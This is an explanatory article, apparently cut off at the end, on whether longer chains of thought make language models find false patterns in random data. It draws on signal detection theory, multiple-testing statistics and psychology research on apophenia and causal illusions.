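# Whether longer reasoning makes AI models more likely to find patterns in pure noise

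## What counts as finding a pattern in noise, and how is it measured?

People sometimes see meaningful connections in random or unrelated things, a tendency psychologists call apophenia. Large language models make similar errors. A model may describe a rule behind randomly generated numbers, or explain how one event caused another when the two merely coincided. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines illusory pattern perception as finding a coherent relationship where the evidence is random, unrelated or too weak to support one. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model states something false. An illusory pattern can connect facts that are all correct.

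Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. This might help them dismiss coincidences, or it might lead them to find more of them. Testing this is difficult because noise is hard to define and reasoning length is hard to control.

### Reasoning before the answer

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer, and reasoning length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in that text. The chain of thought is an imperfect record of how the model reached its answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites experiments in which models usually did not mention the hints that had swayed their answers. A false pattern in an answer therefore may not have started in the chain of thought.

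A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought without being prompted to. Examples include OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek-R1 and the "thinking" versions of Claude and Qwen. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant training method. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, typically given for a correct final answer.

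Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. The usual way to use more of it is to have the model write a longer chain of reasoning, though one can also sample several answers and take the most common. More test-time compute generally helps on mathematics and coding. Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance falls as some resource grows. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers performance.

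### What "no pattern" can mean

Take the series 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. It is the sample random series in the prompt that Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, used to see whether models invent rules for random numbers. Number the terms from n = 0, and this formula reproduces all five exactly:

2 + 31n − 55·n(n−1)/2 + 95·n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − 125·n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24

The formula also predicts that the sixth number will be −68. But any five numbers have a polynomial of degree four or lower that fits them, so we learn nothing about this series in particular from finding one. We can tell that the formula isn't a real pattern from its size, since it needs five coefficients (2, 31, −55, 95, −125) to describe five numbers and is no simpler than a list of the numbers themselves.

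"No pattern" therefore has to mean no rule much shorter than the data. Mathematicians make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. A sequence is random in this sense if its shortest program is about as long as the sequence itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* gives a counting argument that most sequences are random. There are 2^l strings of l binary digits but only 2^(l−k) descriptions that are k digits shorter, and each description yields a single string. So at most one string in 2^k can be shortened by k digits, which is one in 1,024 for ten digits. Rules that compress the data are thus rare in noise, provided the length of a rule includes any exceptions it has to list.

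The definition is limited in practice because the length of a description depends, up to a constant, on the language it is written in, and with only five numbers that constant can outweigh everything else. Also, no program can compute the shortest description of an arbitrary sequence. Experimenters therefore rely on how the data were produced. This brings in a second sense of "random", which describes a process governed by chance rather than a sequence that lacks order. A random process can still produce an orderly sequence, such as a hundred heads in a row from a fair coin. Ishikawa and colleagues dealt with this by drawing integers between 1 and 99 at random and excluding any series that was arithmetic, geometric or in another of their orderly categories. They showed the models five terms as a compromise, because a fit comes too easily with four or fewer (a cubic passes through any four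 points) and the randomness becomes more obvious with six or more.

For tables of real data, the standard method is to shuffle one column, which keeps every variable's values but leaves only chance links between that column and the others. Data that someone has built or shuffled so that the relation in question is absent are called null data, or pure noise. Null data can still contain other patterns. For example, Ishikawa and colleagues also made series that grow by random steps of between 1 and 10. A model is right to describe such a series as increasing, but if it gives a rule for the size of the steps, it has found a pattern in noise.

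### Three kinds of error

Some of the rules that models report contradict the data. If a model describes 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 as alternating between even and odd numbers, it is wrong because the third term, 9, should be even. Anyone can catch this error by checking the rule against the numbers, and a model that spent more of its reasoning on checking could catch it too.

Other rules fit the data by chance, and checking them against the same data won't reveal this. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of experiments comparing people with models, includes a game in which an unknown program has produced 15, 39 and 35, and the player judges whether 41 is likely to come next. Two of the eleven human participants thought so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered ten times and said yes every time, giving the reason that all the numbers so far were odd. Three numbers drawn at random from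 1 to 99 are all odd about one time in eight. The rule might still be right, since a program did produce the numbers. The researchers picked this case because people and models disagreed so sharply, so it shows how a chance fit can arise but not how often. To detect one, a researcher needs new data or knowledge of how the numbers were produced.

A causal story about unrelated events is even harder to mark as wrong. Mai and colleagues gave people and models two scenarios with suggestive coincidences and asked how strongly the events were connected, from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". They treated 4 as the answer that the evidence supports and counted an average above it as an illusory pattern. This convention is reasonable, but no fact makes a rating of 5 mistaken in the way that the number 9 disproves "alternating even and odd". The scenarios leave a causal link plausible, and nobody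 knows the true cause of an invented coincidence, whereas an experimenter who generated the numbers knows that no rule produced them.

Studies also differ in which of these errors they count. Ishikawa and colleagues had a model grade each answer as a correct description that matched how the series was generated, a correct description that didn't match how it was generated, an incorrect description, or a statement that the series was random. On random series, they counted everything except incorrect descriptions as a success, so a rule that happened to fit the series would have passed.

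### False positives, detections and the criterion

A researcher can give a model many datasets, some pure noise and some with a real pattern, and ask whether each contains a pattern. The false-positive rate is the share of pure-noise datasets in which the model reports a pattern, and the detection rate is the share of real-pattern datasets in which it does. For both rates, an abstention such as "there is not enough evidence to say" counts as not reporting a pattern. A study needs both rates because a model that always reports a pattern would score 100% on each.

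Signal detection theory, long a tool of experimental psychology, turns the pair into something more informative. It assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence, and that the observer reports a pattern whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Null cases yield evidence scattered around a low average, real patterns around a higher one. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

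d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The value of c is positive when an observer needs a lot of evidence before reporting a pattern and negative when the observer needs little.

A model with short reasoning might report patterns in 10% of null cases and 60% of real ones, giving a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. If long reasoning raises its false positive rate to 30%, the meaning of that increase depends on how its detection rate has changed.

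| Invented case | False positives | Detections | d′ | c | Accuracy, half the cases null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 10% | 60% | 1.53 | +0.51 | 75% |
| Long reasoning, detections up | 30% | 84% | 1.52 | −0.24 | 77% |
| Long reasoning, detections flat | 30% | 60% | 0.78 | +0.14 | 65% |

If false positives rise from 10% to 30% and detections rise from 60% to 84%, the model tells signal from noise as well as before. Its threshold for reporting a pattern has dropped, and a stricter instruction might raise it again. If detections stay at 60%, sensitivity has halved, and changing the threshold won't restore it. Plain accuracy is a poor guide here because it depends on how many cases are null. In the first case, accuracy rises by two points if half the cases are null, even though false positives triple. If nine in ten are null, as may well happen when someone searches a large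 dataset, accuracy falls from 87% to 71%.

This distinction also appears in real models. Dong and colleagues studied a different yes-or-no decision, whether a situation calls for using a tool. On one benchmark, the small models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b seldom used the tool, while Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time, often wrongly. The researchers could also shift a model's criterion by adding a direction to its internal activations, with no significant change in sensitivity.

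Researchers who test only null data can measure the false-positive rate, but they can't tell a lower criterion from lower sensitivity. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% also makes z infinite, so researchers apply a correction, as *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) does. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false positives and 1 to the number of cases. With it, zero false positives gives a z of about −2.3 in 50 cases and about −3.1 in 500, so d′ depends partly on how many cases the researcher ran.

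The simple formula for d′ also assumes that evidence is equally spread out for null and real cases. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spread when models judged correct against incorrect answers. A slope that would be 1 if the spread were equal was between 0.52 and 0.84. If the slope is 0.6, a model might start with 10% false positives and 60% detections. When it only lowers its criterion until false positives reach 30%, detections rise to 76%, not the 84% expected under equal spread. Its calculated d′ falls from 1.5 to 1.2 although its ability has not changed, so a modest drop in d′ is weak evidence of a real loss.

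### Making a model reason for longer

The crudest comparison is between a reasoning model and an ordinary one, because the two differ in far more than the length of their reasoning. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, even on questions with no answer. A reasoning model might therefore report more patterns because its training discouraged it from answering "I can't tell", regardless of how long it reasons. Switching reasoning on and off within one model is a cleaner comparison. Kraishan, who tested whether longer reasoning reduces six human decision biases, could do this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's thinking version always reason, so Kraishan compared them with sibling models instead.

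Asking an ordinary model to work step by step keeps the model the same but changes the prompt, and the wording may have effects of its own. In Kraishan's experiment, adding a line that told models to restate every number in the prompt slightly reduced anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, on all five questions that tested it. Longer reasoning had no reliable effect on anchoring. Five questions are too few to establish that the added line made a difference (p = 0.057), but the result is reason to suspect that "think step by step" does more than add tokens.

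Models follow reasoning budgets loosely, so varying the budget while keeping the model and question the same may be only a partial remedy. Kraishan requested four token limits through a service that passes queries on to different providers, and logged the reasoning tokens each model actually used. The averages were as follows.

| Ceiling requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
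|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Raising the ceiling from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens increased Claude's reasoning by 42% and barely changed the other models'. For GPT-5.1, the service had converted all three positive ceilings into the same effort level, so plotting false patterns against the requested budget would have produced a flat line and shown nothing about the effect of reasoning length. Budgets written into the prompt are also unreliable. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. Gema and colleagues, who combined token budgets with phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink", found a modest positive correlation between the amount of reasoning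 requested and the amount used, and sensibly plotted their results against the tokens used.

A researcher can also cut the reasoning off at a set limit. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) did this by inserting the marker that closes the reasoning, then letting the model answer. This gives more direct control, but a model whose reasoning is interrupted may give a different answer than if it had aimed for a short one from the start. A hard cap on the whole response is worse because many responses end before reaching an answer. In *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026), 78% to 100% of responses from the unmodified models were unfinished at a cap of 1,024 tokens. On null data, such a cap could make longer reasoning appear to cause false positives. If unfinished responses are scored as "no pattern reported", there will be few false positives at small caps and more at large ones,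 simply because more responses finish.

Another method is to let the model reason for as long as it chooses and sort its answers by length. Gema and colleagues drew five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest and compared accuracy across the ranks. Ranking within a question removes differences in difficulty between questions, which would distort a simpler comparison, but it can't remove the effect of the model being confused on a particular attempt. Hu and colleagues note that wrong answers often come with longer chains of reasoning than right ones, and that length can reflect how unfamiliar a problem is more than how hard it is. With pure noise, the bias could be the opposite. A model that quickly finds a false rule may stop there, while one that correctly finds nothing may first have tried and rejected many rules. Longer chains would then be associated with fewer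 false patterns even if the extra reasoning did nothing to prevent them.

Finally, an AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results, can do more rounds of analysis. Each round adds reasoning, but it also adds another test on the data, and so another chance of a fluke. False findings may therefore increase over many rounds even if the length of the chains of thought has no effect.

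### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose that longer reasoning raises the false-positive rate from 10% to 15%. That is half as many false patterns again, and well worth knowing about. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions that such a comparison requires. Take the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a true difference of this size four times in five. With separate null cases for each condition, the formula becomes:

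n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 683

A common variant gives 686, so the experimenter needs about 690 null cases with short reasoning and another 690 with long reasoning. With 100 per condition, the chance of detecting the difference is about 19%, and the rate would have to rise from 10% to roughly 25% to be detected reliably. A small study that finds no significant effect is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

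Using the same cases for short and long reasoning reduces the number needed, because a series that leads a model to a false rule after short reasoning will often do so after long reasoning too. Miller recommends analysing the difference case by case. If the two sets of outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the number needed falls to about 350 shared cases.

Asking the same question many times is less useful than testing more series. Repeated answers reduce the randomness from the model's own sampling, but they don't show how it would respond to series the experimenter never tried, and Miller warns against treating them as independent. Fourteen answers to each of 50 random series give 700 answers but still cover only 50 series. Kraishan's experiment made 12,350 calls, but its statistical tests are rightly based on 30 decision problems, five for each bias.

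## Why could longer reasoning create false patterns, or remove them?

A model looking for a rule in some numbers can use its reasoning to propose rules or to check them. Hu and colleagues describe long chains of thought as a loop in which the model proposes an idea, develops it step by step, and then verifies, revises or drops it. Longer reasoning allows more rounds of this loop. On pure noise, proposing more rules makes it more likely that one will fit by luck, but more checking can eliminate rules that don't fit. The net effect depends on how the model divides its extra reasoning between proposing and checking, and on what it has to check its rules against.

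### Trying more rules

Suppose a model tests each rule strictly enough that pure noise passes only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this figure the level of the test, α. Noise fails all of m independent tests with probability (1 − α)^m, so the chance of at least one false hit is

1 − (1 − α)^m

With 20 tests at the 5% level, that is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 100 tests it is over 99%.

The rules a model tries are rarely independent. "All the numbers are odd" and "no number is a multiple of four" tend to pass or fail together, and a model that restates one idea in ten ways has run little more than one test. The chance of finding a false pattern depends on the number of distinct rules tried, which may grow much more slowly than the number of tokens.

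A longer search also turns up stronger flukes. Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. If someone compares m noise variables with an outcome over n observations, the largest correlation, ignoring its sign, will on average be no more than roughly

√(2 ln(2m) / n)

The bound includes n because a chance correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. It includes a logarithm because the most extreme of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws. With 50 variables and 100 observations, the bound is √(9.2/100), or 0.30. The largest correlation actually averages about 0.25, still above the 0.20 needed for significance at the 5% level when testing a single variable.

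Increasing the number of variables from 50 to 1,000 raises the bound only to 0.39, whereas increasing the number of observations from 100 to 10,000 cuts it to 0.03. Searching is therefore most dangerous when data are scarce. With five observations, the length of the series that Ishikawa and colleagues showed to their models, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, but an exact calculation gives a typical best correlation of about 0.95 among 50 noise variables.

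### Why the survivors look convincing

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed what happens when an analyst searches a dataset for patterns and then tests them on the same data. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, treated one column as the outcome, and fitted a regression to predict it from the other 50. He then fitted a second regression using only the predictors that passed a significance test at the lenient 25% level.

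Freedman ran this simulation ten times, and a blogger, Alexej (2017), ran it 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox*. In Alexej's runs, the first regression accounted for half of the variation in the outcome, because even 50 columns of noise can account for about half of the variation in 100 rows. The standard test allows for this, and its average p-value (the probability of a fit at least this good if there is only noise) was 0.50, which is no sign of a pattern. The second regression accounted for only 31% of the variation, but its average p-value was 0.011. Some 12 or 13 predictors pass the screen, and that many new noise variables would account for only about 13% of the variation. The second p-value is misleading because its formula is valid only if the predictors were chosen without looking at the outcome.

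Stricter screening doesn't solve this, because it lets fewer noise predictors through but those that pass all look significant. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2010) used smaller noise tables and stepwise selection, a common procedure that adds and drops predictors according to their p-values. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value, here zero, 95% of the time, but the intervals for predictors selected at a 15% level contained it only 41.9% of the time. At a 5% level the figure would be 0%, because a predictor is selected only if its interval excludes zero. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) describes the same extreme case, in which an analyst screens with a test and then repeats it, so every result reported from noise is a false positive.

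Selection also exaggerates weak patterns that are real. When Lukacs and colleagues included one predictor with a true coefficient of 0.05, the average estimate after selection was 0.168, because the procedure mostly picked the predictor in datasets where its effect looked larger by chance. An AI model that searches hard might similarly find a real relation but overstate its strength threefold.

### A search with only one test

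An analyst can have this problem after running a single test. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a hypothetical researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to do differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. The data might show the effect only in men, which would fit a theory that men are more ideological. An effect only in women would have fit another theory. If the data are pure noise, a researcher who looks at both groups and tests only the more promising one at the 5% level will get a significant result 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, of the time.

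Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers who rely on p-values for tests they would have run on other data, because a p-value is itself a statement about data that nobody saw. They discuss the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported evidence of extrasensory perception for erotic images and insisted that the hypothesis came before the data. Gelman and Loken accept his account, but they object that one scientific hypothesis can match many statistical results. For instance, the theory would also have fitted a result in which students did significantly worse than chance.

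Such disputes are hard to settle because nobody can check what a researcher would have done with a different dataset. Experimenters can check this for a language model by giving it thousands of shuffled datasets and counting how often it reports a pattern. Counting the rules in its chain of thought doesn't give the same information, because the model has already processed the numbers before it writes its first rule. A short chain with one rule and one successful check may therefore still be the result of a search.

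### Checking against old data and new

When a model checks a rule in its chain of thought, it mostly compares the rule with the same numbers that suggested it. The model can find contradictions between the rule and the numbers this way, but it can't tell whether the rule fits by chance, however many checks it makes.

Testing on fresh data can remove false patterns. If the best of the 20 rules must also pass a 5% test on data not used in the search, false reports fall from 64% to about 3% (64% × 5%). This protection depends on using the fresh data only once. It weakens if the model can take every rule that passed the first test, try each on the same fresh data, and report any that passes again.

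| Independent rules tried on noise | At least one passes on the original data | The best one also passes on fresh data | Any of them also passes on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 64% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 5.0% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 5.0% | 92% |

Without fresh data, a model could set a stricter threshold. Testing each of 20 rules at 0.25% keeps the chance of any false hit just under 5%. But if a 5% test would detect a real pattern 80% of the time, the stricter test detects it only 41% of the time. In signal detection terms, the stricter threshold only moves the criterion. Fresh data add evidence, so they can also improve sensitivity, the ability to distinguish real patterns from noise.

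A model's false-positive rate can first fall and then rise as it reasons for longer, because it can use the extra reasoning both to check ideas and to propose new ones. Suppose a model always reports the first rule it generates, so it reports a false pattern every time the data are noise. Suppose also that 5% of its ideas fit noise by chance. If it checks its first idea properly and answers "no pattern" when the idea fails, its false-positive rate drops from 100% to 5%. If it instead tries a new idea after each failure and stops only after 20 have failed, the rate climbs back to 64%. The rate therefore depends heavily on when the model gives up, which training may affect if the rewards favour giving an answer.

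Careless checking raises the false-positive rate of the long search. If the model overlooks a contradiction one time in ten, each idea passes with probability 14.5%, and after 20 ideas the false-positive rate is 96%. A second, equally error-prone check of each idea lowers this to 71%. Further checks bring it closer to 64%, but never below.

In practice, models may not check their answers well. Hu and colleagues cite work in which reflecting on an answer rarely led models to change it. They also cite a study of ill-posed questions, in which models noticed early on that a premise was missing but then repeatedly doubted themselves and speculated about what the user meant. A model with that habit might notice that a series looks random and still go on proposing rules.

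Checks done in text also become less reliable as they get longer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave twelve models puzzles that require tracking an exact state through a series of operations. GPT-4o solved 78% of those needing ten steps and 34% of those needing thirty. On one set of these puzzles, models reasoning in text solved 17% to 42%, while models that could hand the computation to a program solved 76% to 94%. The puzzles are harder than checking a rule, since the model has to find the right steps as well as follow them, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Still, the results suggest that a model can probably check a rule against five numbers in text but should use code for a table of 500 rows. Code also makes each further test almost effortless, which is a particular concern with AI agents that search data for many rounds.

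### How plausible was the rule beforehand?

So far a rule has counted as a hit whenever it passed a test, however silly it was. Bayesian statistics also takes into account how plausible the rule was before anyone saw the data:

odds after the data = likelihood ratio × odds before the data

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the pattern is real, divided by the probability of the same data if only chance is at work. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 with a fair coin and are certain with a coin that always lands heads, so the ratio is 1,024. If one coin in 1,000 always lands heads and the rest are fair, then after ten heads the coin is about equally likely to be either kind. After five heads the ratio is only 32, and the odds are still about 31 to 1 that the coin is fair.

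*From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) defines a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the causal theory one currently favours, though not necessarily by enough to overcome the alternative's low prior probability. The five heads fit this definition. On this view, the same kind of reasoning produces both discoveries and superstitions. In 1854 the physician John Snow noticed that cholera deaths in London clustered around a water pump, and he correctly suspected the water. Near the end of the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were falling in clusters. R. D. Clarke later counted how many of 537 bombs had landed in each square of a grid, and the counts matched what chance would produce.

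Griffiths and Tenenbaum found in experiments that people judged the strength of coincidences accurately. They suggest that people reach irrational conclusions because they overestimate how plausible new causes are. If models make the same error, longer reasoning could lead them to see false patterns even when they judge the data correctly, because working out a detailed mechanism could make a cause seem more likely than it is.

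A good theory can also justify belief on very little data. *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (Griffiths, 2004) gives the example of Edmond Halley, who noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had taken similar paths about 76 years apart. Three observations are too few for any significance test, but Newton's physics made it plausible that a single comet was returning on an elliptical orbit. Halley predicted that it would return around 1758, and new data confirmed this when the comet reappeared in December of that year.

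Flexible rules pay a penalty in this framework. Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, measure the randomness of a sequence x as

log P(x | random) − log P(x | regular)

One of their definitions of the second term adds up all the computer programs that output x, halving a program's weight for each extra binary digit of length. Five numbers between 1 and 99 take about 33 binary digits to write down. On average, the coefficients of a polynomial that fits them take at least as many, so its perfect fit is no evidence of a pattern. "All the numbers are odd" is a much shorter rule, and it makes each odd number about twice as probable. Three odd numbers are therefore about 8 times as probable under the rule as without it, and ten are more than 900 times as probable. Whether a factor of 8 is enough to infer the rule depends on how common such rules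 are in the source of the numbers.

The same arithmetic shows how a reasoner should allow for its own search. Suppose a model initially assigns a 50% chance to noise and spreads the other 50% equally over 20 candidate rules, so that each has 2.5%. One candidate passes a test that noise passes one time in 20, and the data eliminate the other 19. The odds of that rule against noise are then 20 × 2.5 to 50, which is even. If the model ignores the 19 failures and gives the surviving rule the whole 50% at the start, it will put the odds at 20 to 1 when they are really even. A chain of thought may help here, because the rejected rules remain in the text. Lukacs and colleagues got a related benefit in their regressions by averaging over all 1,048,576 possible combinations of predictors, weighted by how well the data supported each, instead of choosing one. Their intervals then contained zero about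 as often as they should.

It is harder to become confident that data are random than that they contain a pattern. Williams and Griffiths (2013), in *Why Are People Bad At Randomness*, argue that random-looking data are only weak evidence of a random process, because a systematic process could also have produced them. For example, suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias that is equally likely to take any value. Ten heads in ten tosses favour the biased coin by 93 to 1. Five heads and five tails favour the fair coin by only 2.7 to 1, and even 50 heads in 100 tosses favour it by just 8 to 1. With a short series, the best available answer may therefore be "I can't tell", and more reasoning won't justify a confident answer of "random".

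### Sticking with an early wrong idea

All of this assumes that a model drops a rule when it has reason to. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested whether reasoning models can abandon a bad start. They gave mathematics, science and coding questions to smaller models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. At the start of the model's reasoning, they inserted a wrong solution, a solution to a slightly different question, a solution to an unrelated question, or rambling text. The model could then continue reasoning with no length limit.

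Every kind of passage lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original value. The models could often tell that something was wrong when asked directly. The larger models were nearly perfect at judging whether an unrelated passage addressed the question, but much worse at recognising wrong solutions to the right question, which is the case most like a false rule.

Instructing the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Ending the inserted passage with "But wait, let me think again" helped more, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points after wrong solutions and full solutions to a slightly different question. Accuracy after these passages was still at most about half of what it was without interference. The researchers also read 30 failures of the largest model after a short, unrelated opening. In 28, the model had carried on with the unrelated problem. It stopped to reconsider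 at least once in 29 of the 30, but usually to correct a detail within the wrong line of thought. A chain of thought full of "wait" and "let me check" is therefore poor evidence that the model has reconsidered its basic idea.

The experiment probably overstates how strongly models stick to their own ideas. A model may be less likely to abandon a passage inserted by someone else than a rule it tentatively proposed itself, and some of the full-length passages already ended in a final answer, a natural place to stop. But the short openings, which contained only a tenth of a passage, also misled the models badly. None of the questions involved noise.

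### Predictions

If this account is right, longer reasoning should lead models to report fewer rules that the data contradict, most clearly when the dataset is small enough to check in text or the model can run code. It should lead them to report more rules that fit by chance if they keep proposing new rules and report the best one without testing it on fresh data. That increase should be largest when there are few observations and many possible rules, and a single test on fresh data should remove most of it.

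Measuring how often models detect real rules would help separate these effects. Better checking removes false rules and keeps true ones, so d′ should rise. More searching should raise both false positives and detections, because a longer search also finds real rules that a shorter one would miss.

The account doesn't predict whether longer reasoning makes a model more or less likely to accept causal stories about unrelated events. Usually nothing in the description of the events contradicts the story, so reasoning mainly changes how plausible the cause seems. Considering other explanations, or how often such coincidences happen anyway, should make a model more sceptical, while working out how the cause might operate should make it less sceptical.

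If models mostly stick to their first idea, the length of their reasoning should matter little, and a suggestive hint early in the prompt should matter a lot. If models report steadily fewer false patterns as their reasoning gets longer, even where rules fit by chance, the search account is wrong or incomplete. Models may give up sooner than that account implies, or trust a rule less the more alternatives they tried before it.

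## Do people see more patterns in randomness when they think harder?

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word "apophenia" in 1958, in a work on the early stages of schizophrenia. He used it to mean seeing connections for no good reason and feeling that they are abnormally meaningful. Psychologists have since found milder versions in healthy people. In the 1960s Loren Chapman showed people pairs of words, with each combination appearing equally often. The participants later remembered "bacon" as having appeared with "eggs" more often than with unrelated words. Chapman called this an illusory correlation.

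The best-known example is the "hot hand" in basketball, the belief that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky reported in 1985 that players and spectators held this belief. *Connecting the dots* recounts that successive shots showed no relationship beyond chance. Psychologists treated the hot hand as an illusion for three decades. Then Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that the original analysis was biased against finding streaks.

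The bias shows up even with three tosses of a fair coin. Suppose many people each toss a coin three times and calculate the share of tosses following a head that were also heads. Of the eight equally likely sequences, TTT and TTH have no toss after a head. The shares in HHH, HHT, HTH, HTT, THH and THT are 1, ½, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which average about 42%, not 50%. The average is too low because HHH, with two heads that follow heads, gets the same weight as HTT, which has none. A player who scores equally often after hits and after misses is therefore doing better than chance on this measure. Miller and Sanjurjo found that the bias remains substantial at the sequence lengths researchers often use, and that correcting it reverses the original conclusion. The researchers had misjudged what pure noise would look like, and the spectators may have been right.

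### Causes that have no effect

Psychologists usually study false beliefs about causes with a contingency judgment task. A participant sees a series of cases in which a possible cause is present or absent and an outcome does or doesn't follow, then rates how strongly the cause produces the outcome. The standard measure of the true relationship is

ΔP = P(outcome given cause) − P(outcome without cause)

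According to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, people are good at detecting real relationships in this task. But when ΔP is zero, meaning the outcome is equally common with and without the cause, they tend to report a positive relationship.

In a classic version by Alloy and Abramson, participants chose whether to press a button and then judged how much control they had over a green light. When the button did nothing, participants claimed more control if the light came on often. The invented cases below, each with 40 trials, show how this can happen.

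| Case | Pressed, light on | Pressed, light off | Not pressed, light on | Not pressed, light off | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rarely on | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Light often on | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| Light often on, button often pressed | 24 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |

The button is useless in all three cases, but presses coincide with the light 5, 15 and 24 times respectively. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* cites work by Helena Matute's group and others in which more coincidences led to stronger causal judgments, whether or not the events were related. People seem to give too much weight to these coincidences and too little to the "not pressed" cases. *Causal illusions in the classroom* lists experiments that reproduced the illusion with one trial a day over 24 days, and even with causes that made the outcome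 less likely.

Some illusions of control arise when people find a rule that fits their data by chance. If the light comes on at random 75% of the time and someone presses the button on half of 40 trials, the ΔP they observe will typically differ from zero by about 0.14 in either direction. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* found that people's false claims of control followed such accidental correlations, and that simulated observers with no other bias made similar claims. Accidental correlations can't explain an illusion in the cases in the table, though, because ΔP there is exactly zero.

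More thought could plausibly correct the error in the table if it leads someone to ask how often the light comes on without a press. The study of scientific-method instruction found that it gave some protection. That is evidence for a particular way of thinking, but it doesn't show whether simply thinking for longer would help.

People's motives may also affect how readily they see patterns. Whitson and Galinsky reported in 2008 that making people feel a lack of control led them to see more images in visual noise and suspect more conspiracies. Later researchers have struggled to find such effects. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* describes seven experiments by van Elk and Lodder in which threats to people's sense of control had no effect on magical thinking or on conspiracy and paranormal beliefs. In *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy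 Theory Beliefs?*, Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020) found no effect on conspiracy beliefs in six more studies, although people who felt less in control tended to hold more such beliefs. Most replication attempts changed either the manipulation or the measure, so they don't directly refute the 2008 experiments. A meta-analysis cited in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* found a small effect on belief in specific conspiracies and none on more general measures, so any true effect is probably small.

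### Searching random sequences

A more direct way to study the effect of thinking is to ask people to predict a random sequence. Suppose that a green light comes on 70% of the time and a red light 30%, with each outcome independent of the last. The best strategy is to predict green every time, which is right 70% of the time. Many people instead predict green about 70% of the time and red about 30%. This is called probability matching, and Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, give its accuracy as

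0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

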